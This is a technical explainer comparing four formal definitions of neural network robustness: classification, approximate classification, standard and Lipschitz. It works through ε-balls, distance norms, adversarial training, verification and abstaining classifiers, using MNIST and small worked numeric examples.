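# Four formal definitions of neural network robustness: classification, approximate classification, standard and Lipschitz

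## What a definition of robustness has to specify

A neural network is robust when small changes to its input do not change its behaviour much. Many accurate networks are not robust. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and his co-authors showed that a change too faint for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a different answer. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, gives the example of a handwritten 0. The network classifies the original as a 0 with high confidence and a slightly altered copy as a 5, although a person would read both as a 0. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example.

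The everyday description of robustness is too loose to train for, test or prove. A definition has to specify how small the changes are, how to measure them, which part of the output counts as behaviour, and what to compare that output with. Researchers have made these choices differently, and a network can meet one definition and fail another. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions: classification robustness (CR), approximate classification robustness (ACR), standard robustness (SR) and Lipschitz robustness (LR).

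### A digit classifier as a function

A neural network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. For example, a small classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, takes an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, so an image x is a list of n = 784 numbers. The network returns a score for each digit from 0 to 9, so m = 10.

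Raw scores can have any size and sign. Many classifiers therefore apply softmax, a function that replaces each raw score z with exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all ten scores. The results are positive and add up to 1, and people often read them as probabilities. The predicted digit is the argmax, the position of the largest score. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the argmax, but it does change how their sizes can be interpreted. A score of 0.52 after softmax must be the largest because the scores add up to 1, whereas whether a raw score of 0.52 is the largest depends on the other nine.

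Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to lower a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax score of the true class. A score of 0.9 for the true digit gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Ordinary training computes this loss only at the training images, so it does not directly constrain the network's output at nearby images, where adversarial examples occur.

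The ε-ball around a particular image x̂ of a 7 is the set of all inputs x whose distance from x̂ is at most ε. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the ball is a cube, in which each pixel may move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. It contains infinitely many images, so nobody can check them one at a time.

### The shared template

All four definitions have the same form:

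for all x: if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then P(x).

The four definitions differ only in P, the condition the output must meet. Here y is the true label of x̂, f(x)_y is the score of the true class, and ‖·‖ is a distance between outputs.

- CR: argmax f(x) = y. Every input in the ball gets the required class.
- ACR: f(x)_y ≥ η. Every input in the ball gives the true class a score of at least η.
- SR: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ. No input in the ball moves the output further than δ from the output at x̂.
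- LR: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · |x − x̂|. Within the ball, the output moves at most L times as far as the input did.

Because x̂ is fixed, each formula describes local robustness, meaning robustness around a single image. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that research on formal verification has concentrated largely on this kind. To describe a whole network, people repeat the check around many images and count how many pass. Ideally they would check every ball that matters in use, but nobody has a formal description of that set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that people usually check the balls around the inputs in a test set instead.

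The "if" half of the template also assumes that inputs near x̂ are meaningful and should be treated similarly. This is reasonable for images. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) points out that the assumption fits other data less well. Language models represent a sentence as a point in space, and a ball around that point may contain no other valid sentence. In a controller for an aircraft or a drone, each input is a physical quantity with its own units, and the natural region is often a set of ranges with no central data point, such as the distances and speeds for which an intruder counts as far away and slow. The paper therefore uses a wider template, in which the "if" half can be any combination of fixed upper and lower bounds on the inputs. The ε-ball under the largest-change distance is one such combination.

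### The size of the ball and the choice of distance

A larger ball contains the smaller one, so raising ε can only make a property harder to satisfy. Choosing ε is a judgement about the application, and published values differ widely, even for the same dataset. The Vehicle tutorial verifies an MNIST network at ε = 0.005. MNIST stores brightness in 256 levels, so this allows each pixel to shift by about one level. Flinkow and colleagues use ε = 0.3 on the same images, which allows a shift of about 76 levels.

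A definition also has to specify the norm used to measure distance, because the same ε allows different changes under different norms. If each of the 784 pixels in the image of the 7 changes by 0.1, the image moves 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm, which records the largest change to any coordinate. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length, it moves 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, it moves 78.4. With ε = 0.1, the altered image is within the ball under ℓ∞ but far outside it under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

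None of these norms matches human perception closely. Shifting the digit one pixel to the left makes no difference to a reader, but it can turn black pixels white along the edges of the stroke, which is close to the largest change possible under ℓ∞. Casadio and colleagues themselves call pixel-wise distance crude.

The norm also affects what a computer can prove. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, studied networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, linear inequalities describe the ball exactly. If such a network violates CR, SR or LR under these norms, there is a short certificate of the violation, which records which linear piece each neuron is on. To check it, a computer only has to solve a system of linear inequalities. With the Euclidean norm, the system is no longer linear and Wurm's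 proof fails. This difference also matters in practice because Marabou, the verifier in the Vehicle tutorial, works with linear arithmetic.

Standard and Lipschitz robustness need a second distance, between outputs, and it matters whether this is measured before or after softmax. Casadio and colleagues left softmax out of their experiments because Marabou could not handle it. They limited the scores to the range from −100 to 100 and allowed the output to move by δ = 10. After softmax, no score can change by more than 1, so every network would pass with that δ under ℓ∞.

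### Finding perturbed inputs during training

A training procedure can only look at finitely many points of the ball, and somebody has to decide how to pick them. The simplest way is to draw them at random. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) instead computes in which direction each pixel would raise the loss and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

x = x̂ + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps and moves the point back to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), whose *DL2* system trains networks with logical constraints, describe this training as a game between an adversary, which searches for an input that violates the property, and an optimiser, which adjusts the weights so that the property holds there.

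The sampling method is part of the training procedure, not the definition of robustness, although Casadio and colleagues list it with ε and the distance among the things an engineer has to specify. The definition covers every x in the ball, however anyone searches it. Engineers can therefore choose the sampling method and the property independently.

### What to compare the output with

Finally, a definition has to specify whether to compare the output at x with the true label, the class that the network predicts at x̂, or the full list of scores at x̂. The choice between the label and the predicted class matters only when the network misclassifies x̂.

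Suppose that, after softmax, the classifier assigns our image of a 7 a score of 0.90 for the digit 1 and only 0.08 for the digit 7, and that no score changes by more than 0.01 anywhere in the ball. The network misclassifies the image, but its output is very stable within the ball.

- Against the true label it fails. The required class is 7, and x̂ itself already gets a 1.
- Against the predicted class it passes, because every image in the ball gets a 1.
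- Against the full output it passes for any δ of 0.01 or more.

A network can also pass a test on its predicted class but fail one on its full output. If the score for 1 dropped from 0.90 to 0.60 somewhere in the ball and the score for 7 rose to 0.38, the predicted class would still be 1, but the output would have moved by 0.30, which is more than δ = 0.05 allows.

Recent work uses different reference points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the argmax at the perturbed input with the argmax at the original, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) bounds the deviation from the network's output at the original input. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) gives a formula in which the user supplies the target class that serves as the reference point. Wurm's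 account of classification robustness (CR) is similarly loose. The text says that the perturbed input must keep the classification of x̂, but the formula requires it to get a class j that is given as part of the problem. The two agree only if j is the network's own prediction for x̂.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what the prediction on the perturbed input is compared with. Some authors count an attack as successful when the prediction changes, others when it differs from the true label of the original input. Diochnos and colleagues prefer to compare it with the true label of the perturbed input, since only a mismatch there guarantees that the network has made a mistake. If small perturbations never change the true label, this gives the same result as using the original label. If the network also classifies the original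 inputs correctly, it gives the same result as checking whether the prediction changes. Neither condition holds in general, but nobody has labelled the infinitely many images in the ball, so definitions meant for verifiers use x̂ as the reference instead.

Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare with the network's own output rather than the label because of how training with constraints works. Such training minimises α times the ordinary loss plus β times a constraint loss, which penalises violations of the property. The ordinary loss already rewards accuracy. If the constraint loss compares with the label, it penalises our stable but mistaken classifier for its mistake, and β no longer controls robustness alone. This is a good argument about how to build a loss, but it does not settle what a user should require of a finished system, where a stable wrong answer may be as harmful as an unstable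 one.

### Where the four definitions came from

The comparison began when Casadio and colleagues wrote out, as logical formulas, the goals of several families of training methods meant to produce robustness. The formulas differed. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images under the original labels, which leads to CR. They matched SR with adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst input it can find in the ball. Lipschitz training limits how fast the output can change, and its property is LR. ACR comes from DL2, where one example constraint sets a minimum for the raw score of the true class.

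The property is explicit in Lipschitz training and DL2, but the match between adversarial training and SR is an interpretation. The objective of adversarial training contains the true label but no δ. Casadio and colleagues assume a δ when they translate the procedure into logical terms. Adversarial training could also be read as an attempt at CR, and Flinkow and colleagues, including Casadio, describe its aim as giving similar inputs the same class label.

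The names and formulas changed between versions of the work. The April 2021 preprint defines "approximate classification robustness", a stand-in for CR that a training loss can use. The version revised for the 2022 conference on Computer Aided Verification calls the same property "strong classification robustness" (SCR), but the name fits only when η is high enough. The 2021 formulas for SR and LR measured the distance from the label y, written as a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, although the text already gave reasons for comparing with f(x̂). The 2022 formulas use f(x̂), so a wrong prediction at x̂ no longer counts as a failure of robustness. For our misread 7, the score of the true class is 0.92 away from its value in the label, so with δ = 0.05 the classifier fails the 2021 form of SR and passes the 2022 form.

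### Training for a property, attacking it and proving it

Once P is fixed, one can use the formula in different ways, which give different kinds of evidence. Training for a property means adding a penalty for violations. DL2 translates a condition of the form "a ≤ b" into the penalty max(a − b, 0), which is zero exactly when the condition holds. For SR the penalty is max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ). With δ = 0.05, an output that moves by 0.30 receives a penalty of 0.25, and one that moves by 0.01 receives none. The optimiser lowers this penalty at the points it has sampled, but Flinkow and colleagues concede that such methods give almost no formal guarantees about the rest of the ball.

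An attack searches for a counterexample while the network's weights stay fixed. Finding one refutes the property for that x̂. A failed search leaves the question open, though a more thorough search gives stronger evidence that the property holds. Flinkow and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network that classified 99.30% of test images correctly, then checked SR on it with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The condition held for 85.64% of the images when they tested one random sample from each ball, which would suggest a fairly robust network, but for only 0.49% when PGD chose the sample.

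A proof covers the whole ball, including points that no search visited. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results from a verifier, the program that attempts such a proof: the property holds, there is a counterexample, or the result is inconclusive. The verifier Marabou can be inconclusive because it runs out of time or cannot fully resolve a non-linear activation function. Complete verifiers can in principle always decide whether a property holds, but the time they need grows exponentially in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers save time by approximating, but they often fail to prove true properties of deep networks. In the Vehicle tutorial, Marabou proves label-based robustness for two MNIST images, using nine queries for each. At ε = 0.005, the proof covers shifts of up to about one grey level per pixel around those two images.

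## Classification robustness

Classification robustness, CR(ε), requires argmax f(x) = y for every x in the ε-ball around x̂, where y is the true label of x̂. It depends only on which class gets the largest score.

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes a single number x and has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2x + 1). The score for class 0 is 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, and the score for class 1 is −h₁ + h₂ + 2. At x̂ = 0 the scores are 2 and 3, so the network predicts class 1. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is zero and class 1 leads by 1, so CR holds at x̂ = 0 with ε = 1. At x = 2 the scores are 8 and 6 and the network predicts class 0, so CR fails if the ball around x̂ includes that point.

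Above x = 1, the scores simplify to 4x and x + 4, which are equal at x = 4/3. CR therefore holds for every ε below 4/3. At ε = 4/3 the ball includes a tie, so whether CR holds depends on how the definition treats ties. Anderson and colleagues require the correct class to score strictly higher than the others, so a tie violates CR. Wurm allows equal scores, so CR still holds. Exact ties are rare in practice, but they matter when CR has to hold at every possible input.

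### Which class the ball must have

The literature uses the name for several conditions that differ in the class they require.

- True-label CR: every input in the ball gets the true label of x̂.
- Predicted-class CR: every input in the ball gets the class that the network predicts at x̂.
- Single-class CR: there is some class that every input in the ball gets. Wurm calls this "arbitrary" classification robustness.

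*Property-driven Training* (Casadio, Daggitt et al., 2021), the April 2021 preprint of the four-way comparison, defines robustness relative to the true label, while *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses the predicted class. Authors do not always distinguish the two. The introduction of *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang et al., 2026) describes local robustness as predicting every perturbed input correctly, but the paper's formula compares those predictions with the network's own prediction at the original input.

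True-label CR is the same as predicted-class CR plus a correct prediction at x̂. This is why the stable but mistaken classifier in the previous section satisfied predicted-class CR but not true-label CR. Similarly, a network that returns the digit 1 for every image satisfies predicted-class CR at every image and for every ε, but it satisfies true-label CR only on images of a 1, roughly a tenth of MNIST. A score for predicted-class CR therefore means little unless the network's accuracy is reported with it. Some papers combine the two in one score. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports "verified-robust accuracy", the share of points that the network classifies correctly and for which the paper's method can prove predicted-class CR. This equals the share for which the method can prove true-label CR.

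True-label CR suits tests on labelled data, but it can't be checked on a system in use, because the inputs arrive without labels. Leino and Fredrikson raise this objection to a related definition that depends on the true class. Predicted-class CR doesn't need labels, so it suits checks on a running system.

Single-class CR and predicted-class CR can differ only if there is a tie for the top score at x̂, because x̂ is in the ball and the shared class must therefore have the top score there. Suppose classes 1 and 2 tie at x̂, class 2 leads everywhere else in the ball, and the software breaks ties in favour of the lower number. The network then predicts class 1 at x̂ and class 2 around it, so predicted-class CR fails, while single-class CR holds with class 2. Wurm needed the separate definition for a theoretical reason. With some activation functions, a computer may be unable to determine exactly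 which score is largest at x̂, so it cannot compute the prediction and then check the ball for that class, but it can still try each class in turn.

### Comparing with the true class of the perturbed input

If someone adds a short stroke to a 1, it may become a 7, and a classifier that changes its answer is then right to do so. The definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer, which they call the error-region definition, allows for this. Writing c(x) for the true class of x, it requires

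for all x: if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then argmax f(x) = c(x).

It and CR can each hold without the other. Suppose the input is a single number, the true class is A below 0.475 and B from 0.475 upwards, and we check x̂ = 0.40 with ε = 0.1. The ball runs from 0.30 to 0.50.

- A perfect classifier switches from A to B at 0.475. It violates CR, because an input of 0.49 gets class B and x̂ is an A. It satisfies the error-region definition, because 0.49 really is a B.
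- A classifier that switches at 0.52 gives class A to the whole ball and satisfies all three variants of CR. It violates the error-region definition, because it also calls 0.49 an A.

Diochnos and colleagues also showed that the difference can be large for learned classifiers. Their inputs were lists of 100 random bits, and the true rule was that an input is positive if certain bits are all 1. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a requirement whenever a positive example contradicts it. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one input in a million is positive, so the algorithm almost never receives a positive example and keeps all 100 requirements. To change this classifier's prediction, an attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 changes on average. To make the classifier wrong, the attacker only has to turn the roughly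 10 zeros among the 20 relevant bits into 1s, because the input is then positive and the classifier still labels it negative. The classifier therefore looks about five times as robust when measured by changes of prediction as it does under the error-region definition.

The error-region definition is hard to satisfy even when the true class is known at every point of the ball, as it is for an artificial rule about bits. For uniformly random bits, the same authors proved that any classifier with a 1% error rate has mistakes close to most inputs. When the number of bits n is large, an attacker who can change about 1.17√n of them can cause errors on half of all inputs. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 changes. They note that their result does not cover the distributions that images come from.

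### Where CR applies and how easy it is to read

CR applies only to classifiers, because it needs an argmax. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of a network that operates a car's adaptive cruise control. The network outputs a control action, and similar situations should not lead to drastically different actions. Engineers could divide the output into classes such as "brake" and "accelerate", but then even a tiny change in the output would count as a failure if it crossed a class boundary.

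Where CR applies, it is the easiest of the four definitions to explain. Casadio and colleagues rate it highest for interpretability because ε is its only parameter. Under ℓ∞, for example, the full property can be stated as "No change of up to 0.1 per pixel turns this 7 into another digit."

Because CR is so simple, it does not distinguish between a wide lead for the correct class and a narrow one. It also treats all changes of class alike. Leino and Fredrikson point out that mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is an understandable error, but under CR it counts as much as mistaking the leopard for a lorry.

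### Data augmentation

Casadio and colleagues link CR to data augmentation, a training method that can use copies from an ε-ball. It can also use changes that an ε-ball describes badly, such as rotating or shifting the digit, as long as they don't change its meaning.

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the true class's score rises, even after that score is the highest, whereas CR does not require any further increase. Engineers use a substitute like cross-entropy because argmax has no useful gradient for training. This problem also motivates approximate classification robustness.

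A more serious gap is that augmentation covers only the copies that are added. Casadio and colleagues added two for each training image in their experiments. A simplified calculation shows why randomly chosen copies will almost never include the worst images in the ball. Suppose that the lead of the digit 7 over the runner-up changes linearly near x̂, and that changing any one of the 784 pixels by t raises or lowers the lead by wt, depending on the pixel. Let the lead at x̂ be 10w and let ε = 0.1.

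- An attacker moves every pixel by the full 0.1 in the harmful direction. The lead falls by 784 × 0.1w = 78.4w, almost eight times what is needed to change the class.
- A random sample moves each pixel by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, so the helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is 0.1w × √(784/3), or about 1.6w.

A random sample changes the class only if it falls more than six standard deviations from the average, which happens less than once in a hundred million draws. Yet the ball contains images that change the output by many times the amount needed to reverse the prediction. The worst-case change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical random change grows only with its square root, so the gap widens as images get larger.

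Real networks are not linear, but experiments show the same effect. When Casadio and colleagues tested their networks on random samples from the balls, 100% of the samples met standard robustness and more than 98% met approximate classification robustness. They considered these figures deceptively high and left them out of their main comparison. Adding images found by FGSM or PGD, with their original labels, can make augmentation more useful.

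### When two balls overlap

In another example with single-number inputs, a training point of class A is at 0.40 and one of class B is at 0.55. With ε = 0.1, true-label CR at 0.40 requires class A for every input from 0.30 to 0.50, and at 0.55 it requires class B for every input from 0.45 to 0.65. An input of 0.47 is in both ranges and would need both classes, so no classifier can satisfy true-label CR at both points, regardless of its size or training.

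Leino and colleagues prove in general that if a classifier satisfies predicted-class CR at two points and gives them different classes, the points must be more than 2ε apart. The points here are 0.15 apart, so ε must be below 0.075. With ε = 0.07, a classifier that switches classes at 0.475 satisfies CR at both points. With ε = 0.1, a classifier can satisfy predicted-class CR at both points only by giving them the same class, which misclassifies one of them.

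Data augmentation turns the contradiction into conflicting training data. An engineer who samples both balls evenly adds about as many points labelled A as points labelled B between 0.45 and 0.50. The best the network can do there is give each class a softmax score of 0.5, which leaves a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69 that further training cannot reduce. Casadio and colleagues warn that on a dataset with many ambiguous images, training for CR will significantly reduce accuracy and may make the network less robust.

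They conclude that training for CR assumes that the training points lie away from every decision boundary. They think this is usually true, because most datasets give each input a single label rather than a probability for each class. That reason is weak, because the points at 0.40 and 0.55 have one label each and their balls still overlap. A single label reflects how people annotated the data and doesn't show how far the input is from the nearest example of another class, so that distance must be measured.

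### CR at every input

The problem gets worse if CR has to hold at every input, not only at the training points. Suppose a classifier never has ties and satisfies CR everywhere with ε = 0.1. The inputs 0.40 and 0.50 are within ε of each other, so they must get the same class. The same is true of 0.50 and 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70, and so on. Since such steps connect any two inputs, the classifier must give every input the same class.

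Allowing ties lets a function satisfy classification robustness and still assign different classes to different inputs, as an example by Wurm shows. His function takes a number x and returns two scores that add up to 1. The second score is larger when x is below −1/2, and the first is larger when x is above 1/2. In between, both scores are exactly 1/2, so the input can count as either class. No small step therefore leads from an input that can only be class 2 to one that can only be class 1.

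Wurm describes the function as globally robust with ε = 1, but this does not follow from his definition. The ball of radius 1 around 0 contains −1, which can only be class 2, and 1, which can only be class 1. The largest radius that works at every input is 1/2. In general, the strip must be 2ε wide for every ball of radius ε to have a single class. The value 1 is correct for the weaker condition that any two inputs at most 1 apart can share a class.

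Wurm calls such functions very artificial, because ordinary training does not produce regions in which two scores are exactly equal. Under the strict rule of Anderson and colleagues, the example fails because every input in the strip is a violation. CR at every input is therefore not a sensible goal for an ordinary classifier. Researchers have responded by restricting the inputs at which CR must hold or by changing what the classifier may answer.

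### Measuring how far apart the classes are

One reply is that CR only has to hold around real data, and real classes may have enough empty space between them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet. Balls of radius ε around two images cannot overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart.

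| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The balls are separate on all four datasets. On MNIST they would stay separate up to an ε of about 0.37, which is above the 0.3 that Flinkow and colleagues used.

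Yang and colleagues then prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is right at every data point and throughout the ball of radius r around it. Their classifier assigns x to the nearest class. A data point is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After moving by at most r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r from the others, so no other class is closer. With our two points and r = 0.07, an attacker can move the A from 0.40 to 0.47, which is 0.07 from the original A and 0.08 from the B, so the classifier still labels it A.

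This is good but limited evidence that true-label CR is consistent on these datasets at the usual ε. The measurements exclude a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. They also cover only the images in the datasets, and the full range of images that a system might meet could include closer pairs. Two images can be far apart in ℓ∞ distance and still look alike, because a single pixel can produce a large distance, so two nearly identical drawings, one labelled 1 and the other 7, could pass this test.

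The proof also doesn't show that training will find such a classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) questions that step using a family of artificial data distributions. For each distribution, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists, and a learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. But the sign of a single input coordinate is enough to predict the label, and a classifier that relies on it fails when a perturbation reverses that sign. Good ordinary accuracy and the existence of a robust classifier are therefore not enough to show that a learner will find the robust one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in practice. The most robust training methods they tested did much better on training images than on test images, which they attribute to the methods rather than the data.

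### Allowing the classifier to abstain

Another approach is to let the classifier abstain near a boundary, which Leino and colleagues do by adding an extra output, ⊥. They call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs at most ε apart, it assigns both the same class or outputs ⊥ for at least one of them. A strip at least ε wide, where the classifier outputs ⊥, must therefore separate regions of different classes.

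This resolves the conflict between 0.40 and 0.55 at ε = 0.1. The classifier can return A below 0.42, B above 0.53 and ⊥ (a refusal) in between. It then classifies both training points correctly, and no change of 0.1 turns an A into a B. The guarantee is weaker than CR, however, because a change of 0.1 can still turn the correct answer at 0.40 into a refusal.

Leino and colleagues decide when the network should abstain by using an upper bound K on how fast each score can change as the input moves. Suppose the top score is 6, the runner-up is 3, and K is 10 for both, so neither can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. Within ε = 0.1, the top score can fall to 5 at most and the runner-up can rise to 4 at most, so the top class keeps its lead and the network answers. Within ε = 0.2, the scores could become 4 and 5, so the network abstains. When the network answers, CR holds for its prediction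 at that input. This method reached 63% verified-robust accuracy on MNIST for a Euclidean radius of 1.58.

A classifier that always abstains meets the definition trivially, so the share of inputs it answers matters as much as the guarantee. The hope is that it will abstain only on inputs unlike any real data, which again requires well-separated classes. If the bound K is looser than necessary, the network also rejects safe inputs. The application must also tolerate abstentions. This works for mail sorting, where a person can handle rejected letters, but not for a self-driving car that must decide what to do at a junction.

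*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) uses a simpler rule. It gives an input the class of the nearest training example in the network's internal representation, provided that example is within a set distance τ. Otherwise the classifier abstains by answering "don't know". If we apply the rule directly to our two points with τ = 0.04, an attacker who moves the A by 0.1 can reach 0.50. This is 0.05 from the B, so the classifier abstains. The rule is provably robust in the paper's setting, but only because abstaining does not count as an error. The paper also proves a hardness result in that setting for classifiers that must always answer.

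### Letting the radius vary

A single ε for a whole dataset may be too large around some points and needlessly small around others. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the ball around each data point with the set of all inputs that are closer to that point than to any point of the other class.

If we add a second B at 0.95 to our example, the two letters tolerate different shifts. The region around the A at 0.40 ends at 0.475, halfway to the nearest B, so the A tolerates an upward shift of almost 0.075. The region around the new B begins at 0.675, halfway to the A, so the new B tolerates a downward shift of almost 0.275. A fixed radius would have to be less than 0.075 everywhere, so the engineer would lose most of the protection available at 0.95.

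A classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest real data satisfies this condition without losing any accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every point. These results are for two classes and assume exact knowledge of where each class occurs. For finite data, they prove that some methods approach the ideal as the dataset grows, including nearest-neighbour classifiers that use enough neighbours, but they do not prove this for neural networks. Variable regions also make CR harder to interpret, because there is no longer a single ε to report.

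### Treating some classes as interchangeable

A satellite image may show both a highway and a pasture. Either label would be reasonable, so a switch between them may not matter. Leino and Fredrikson therefore let the network return a small set of classes. Under relaxed top-K robustness, the set of the k highest-scoring classes must stay the same throughout the ball for some k up to K. If "highway" and "pasture" swap places but remain the top two, the network satisfies this definition with K = 2.

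The printed formula is weaker than this description because it allows a different k for each perturbed input. Suppose the scores at x̂ rank highway, pasture and forest in that order. One perturbed image swaps highway and pasture, so it has the same top two classes in a different order. Another swaps pasture and forest, so its top class is still highway. Both images satisfy the formula, although neither the top class nor the top pair stays the same throughout the ball. The paper's certification method uses one k for the whole ball, so its guarantee matches the description.

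Their second definition, affinity robustness, lets a person list in advance which classes may be grouped together. Both definitions assume that confusion within a group is harmless. That is plausible for highways and pastures, but in other applications somebody has to justify the groups.

### Restricting the property to confident inputs

The last approach still compares every pair of nearby inputs, but requires them to share a class only where the network is confident, meaning that its top softmax score exceeds a threshold κ. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale et al., 2024) requires that if the network is confident at x, every input within ε of x gets the same class as x. Near a boundary between two classes, both scores are about 0.5, so the network is not confident and the predicted class may change. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying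 Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adds a symmetric version, in which the two inputs must share a class only if the network is confident at both.

The original version needs an uncertain strip about 2ε wide around the boundary, because a confident A must be more than ε away from every input classified as B, and a confident B must be equally far from every A. In the symmetric version, only the confident regions have to be ε apart, so a strip half as wide is enough. The strip resembles the one in which Leino and colleagues' classifier abstains, except that here the network still gives an answer and the user has to notice the low confidence.

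Proving such a property is harder than proving CR around one image, because both inputs can vary and the verifier has to analyze two runs of the network at once. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* reports that the earlier tool by Athavale and colleagues often produced false counterexamples. Whenever the new tool proved the property and the old one reported a violation, the violation was false.

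A network that is never confident trivially satisfies both versions. The more important assumption is that low confidence appears where the classes actually meet. Neither version uses the true label, so a network that is confidently and consistently wrong about a whole region also satisfies both.

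## Approximate classification robustness

Approximate classification robustness, ACR(ε, η), requires the true class's score, f(x)_y, to be at least η for every x in the ε-ball around x̂. For example, with softmax scores and η = 0.52, an image of a 7 satisfies ACR if the score for 7 is at least 0.52 for every image in the ball.

### Why argmax is no use to an optimiser

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so the loss has to change when the weights change slightly. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, and a perturbed 7 gets softmax scores of 0.45 for the digit 1 and 0.40 for the digit 7. A small adjustment of the weights moves the scores to 0.44 and 0.41. This is an improvement, but argmax still returns the digit 1, so the loss is still 1. The gradient is zero and doesn't show which adjustments would help.

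The problem is that argmax's derivative is zero everywhere except at ties, where it is undefined. Casadio and colleagues attribute the problem to argmax not being differentiable, which is slightly inaccurate because DL2 only needs functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. Fischer and colleagues instead constrained the score of the true class, which changes gradually with the weights, and listed a threshold of 0.52.

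### When ACR implies CR

If the scores come from softmax and η is above 0.5, ACR implies true-label CR with no ties. At every x in the ball, the true class scores more than 0.5, so the other classes' scores sum to less than 0.5 and none of them can match it.

Casadio and colleagues recommend η > 0.5 and write that the implication fails for η ≤ 0.5. This is correct for two classes, since both can score exactly 0.5. With three or more, η = 0.5 is enough, because the other classes' scores are all positive and sum to at most 0.5, so each is below 0.5.

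When η is below 0.5, ACR does not imply CR. For example, let η = 0.4 and suppose the network gives some input in the ball a score of 0.42 for the true class, 0.48 for a second class and 0.10 for a third. This input satisfies ACR because the true class scores above the threshold, but the network violates CR because it predicts the second class.

CR doesn't imply ACR at η = 0.52 either. Suppose there are ten classes, and throughout the ball the true class scores 0.30 and the other nine about 0.078 each. CR holds because the true class has the highest score, but ACR fails at every input because 0.30 is below 0.52. CR guarantees only that the true class scores at least the average, which is 0.1 with ten classes and 0.001 with a thousand, so the gap between this guaranteed score and the 0.52 threshold grows with the number of classes.

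### "Approximate" and "strong"

In the 2021 name, "approximate" means that ACR stands in for CR during training. It doesn't mean that ACR allows a few violations or need only hold with high probability.

The 2022 name, "strong classification robustness", is accurate when η is above 0.5 and the scores come from softmax, because ACR is then stricter than CR. A proof of ACR then also proves CR, but a counterexample to ACR may be an image that the network still classifies correctly.

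### What the threshold measures

The proof above depends on softmax, and softmax itself has a setting that affects the result. Many systems divide the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A higher temperature brings the scores closer together. If the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the true class has the 2, the softmax scores are:

| Temperature | True class | Second class | Third class | At least 0.52? |
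|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | No |

The predicted class is the same in all three rows, so the temperature never affects CR. It can, however, change whether a network satisfies ACR. Halving the weights and biases of the last layer, with the temperature unchanged, has the same effect and gives the scores in the bottom row. Two networks that classify every input identically can therefore differ in ACR.

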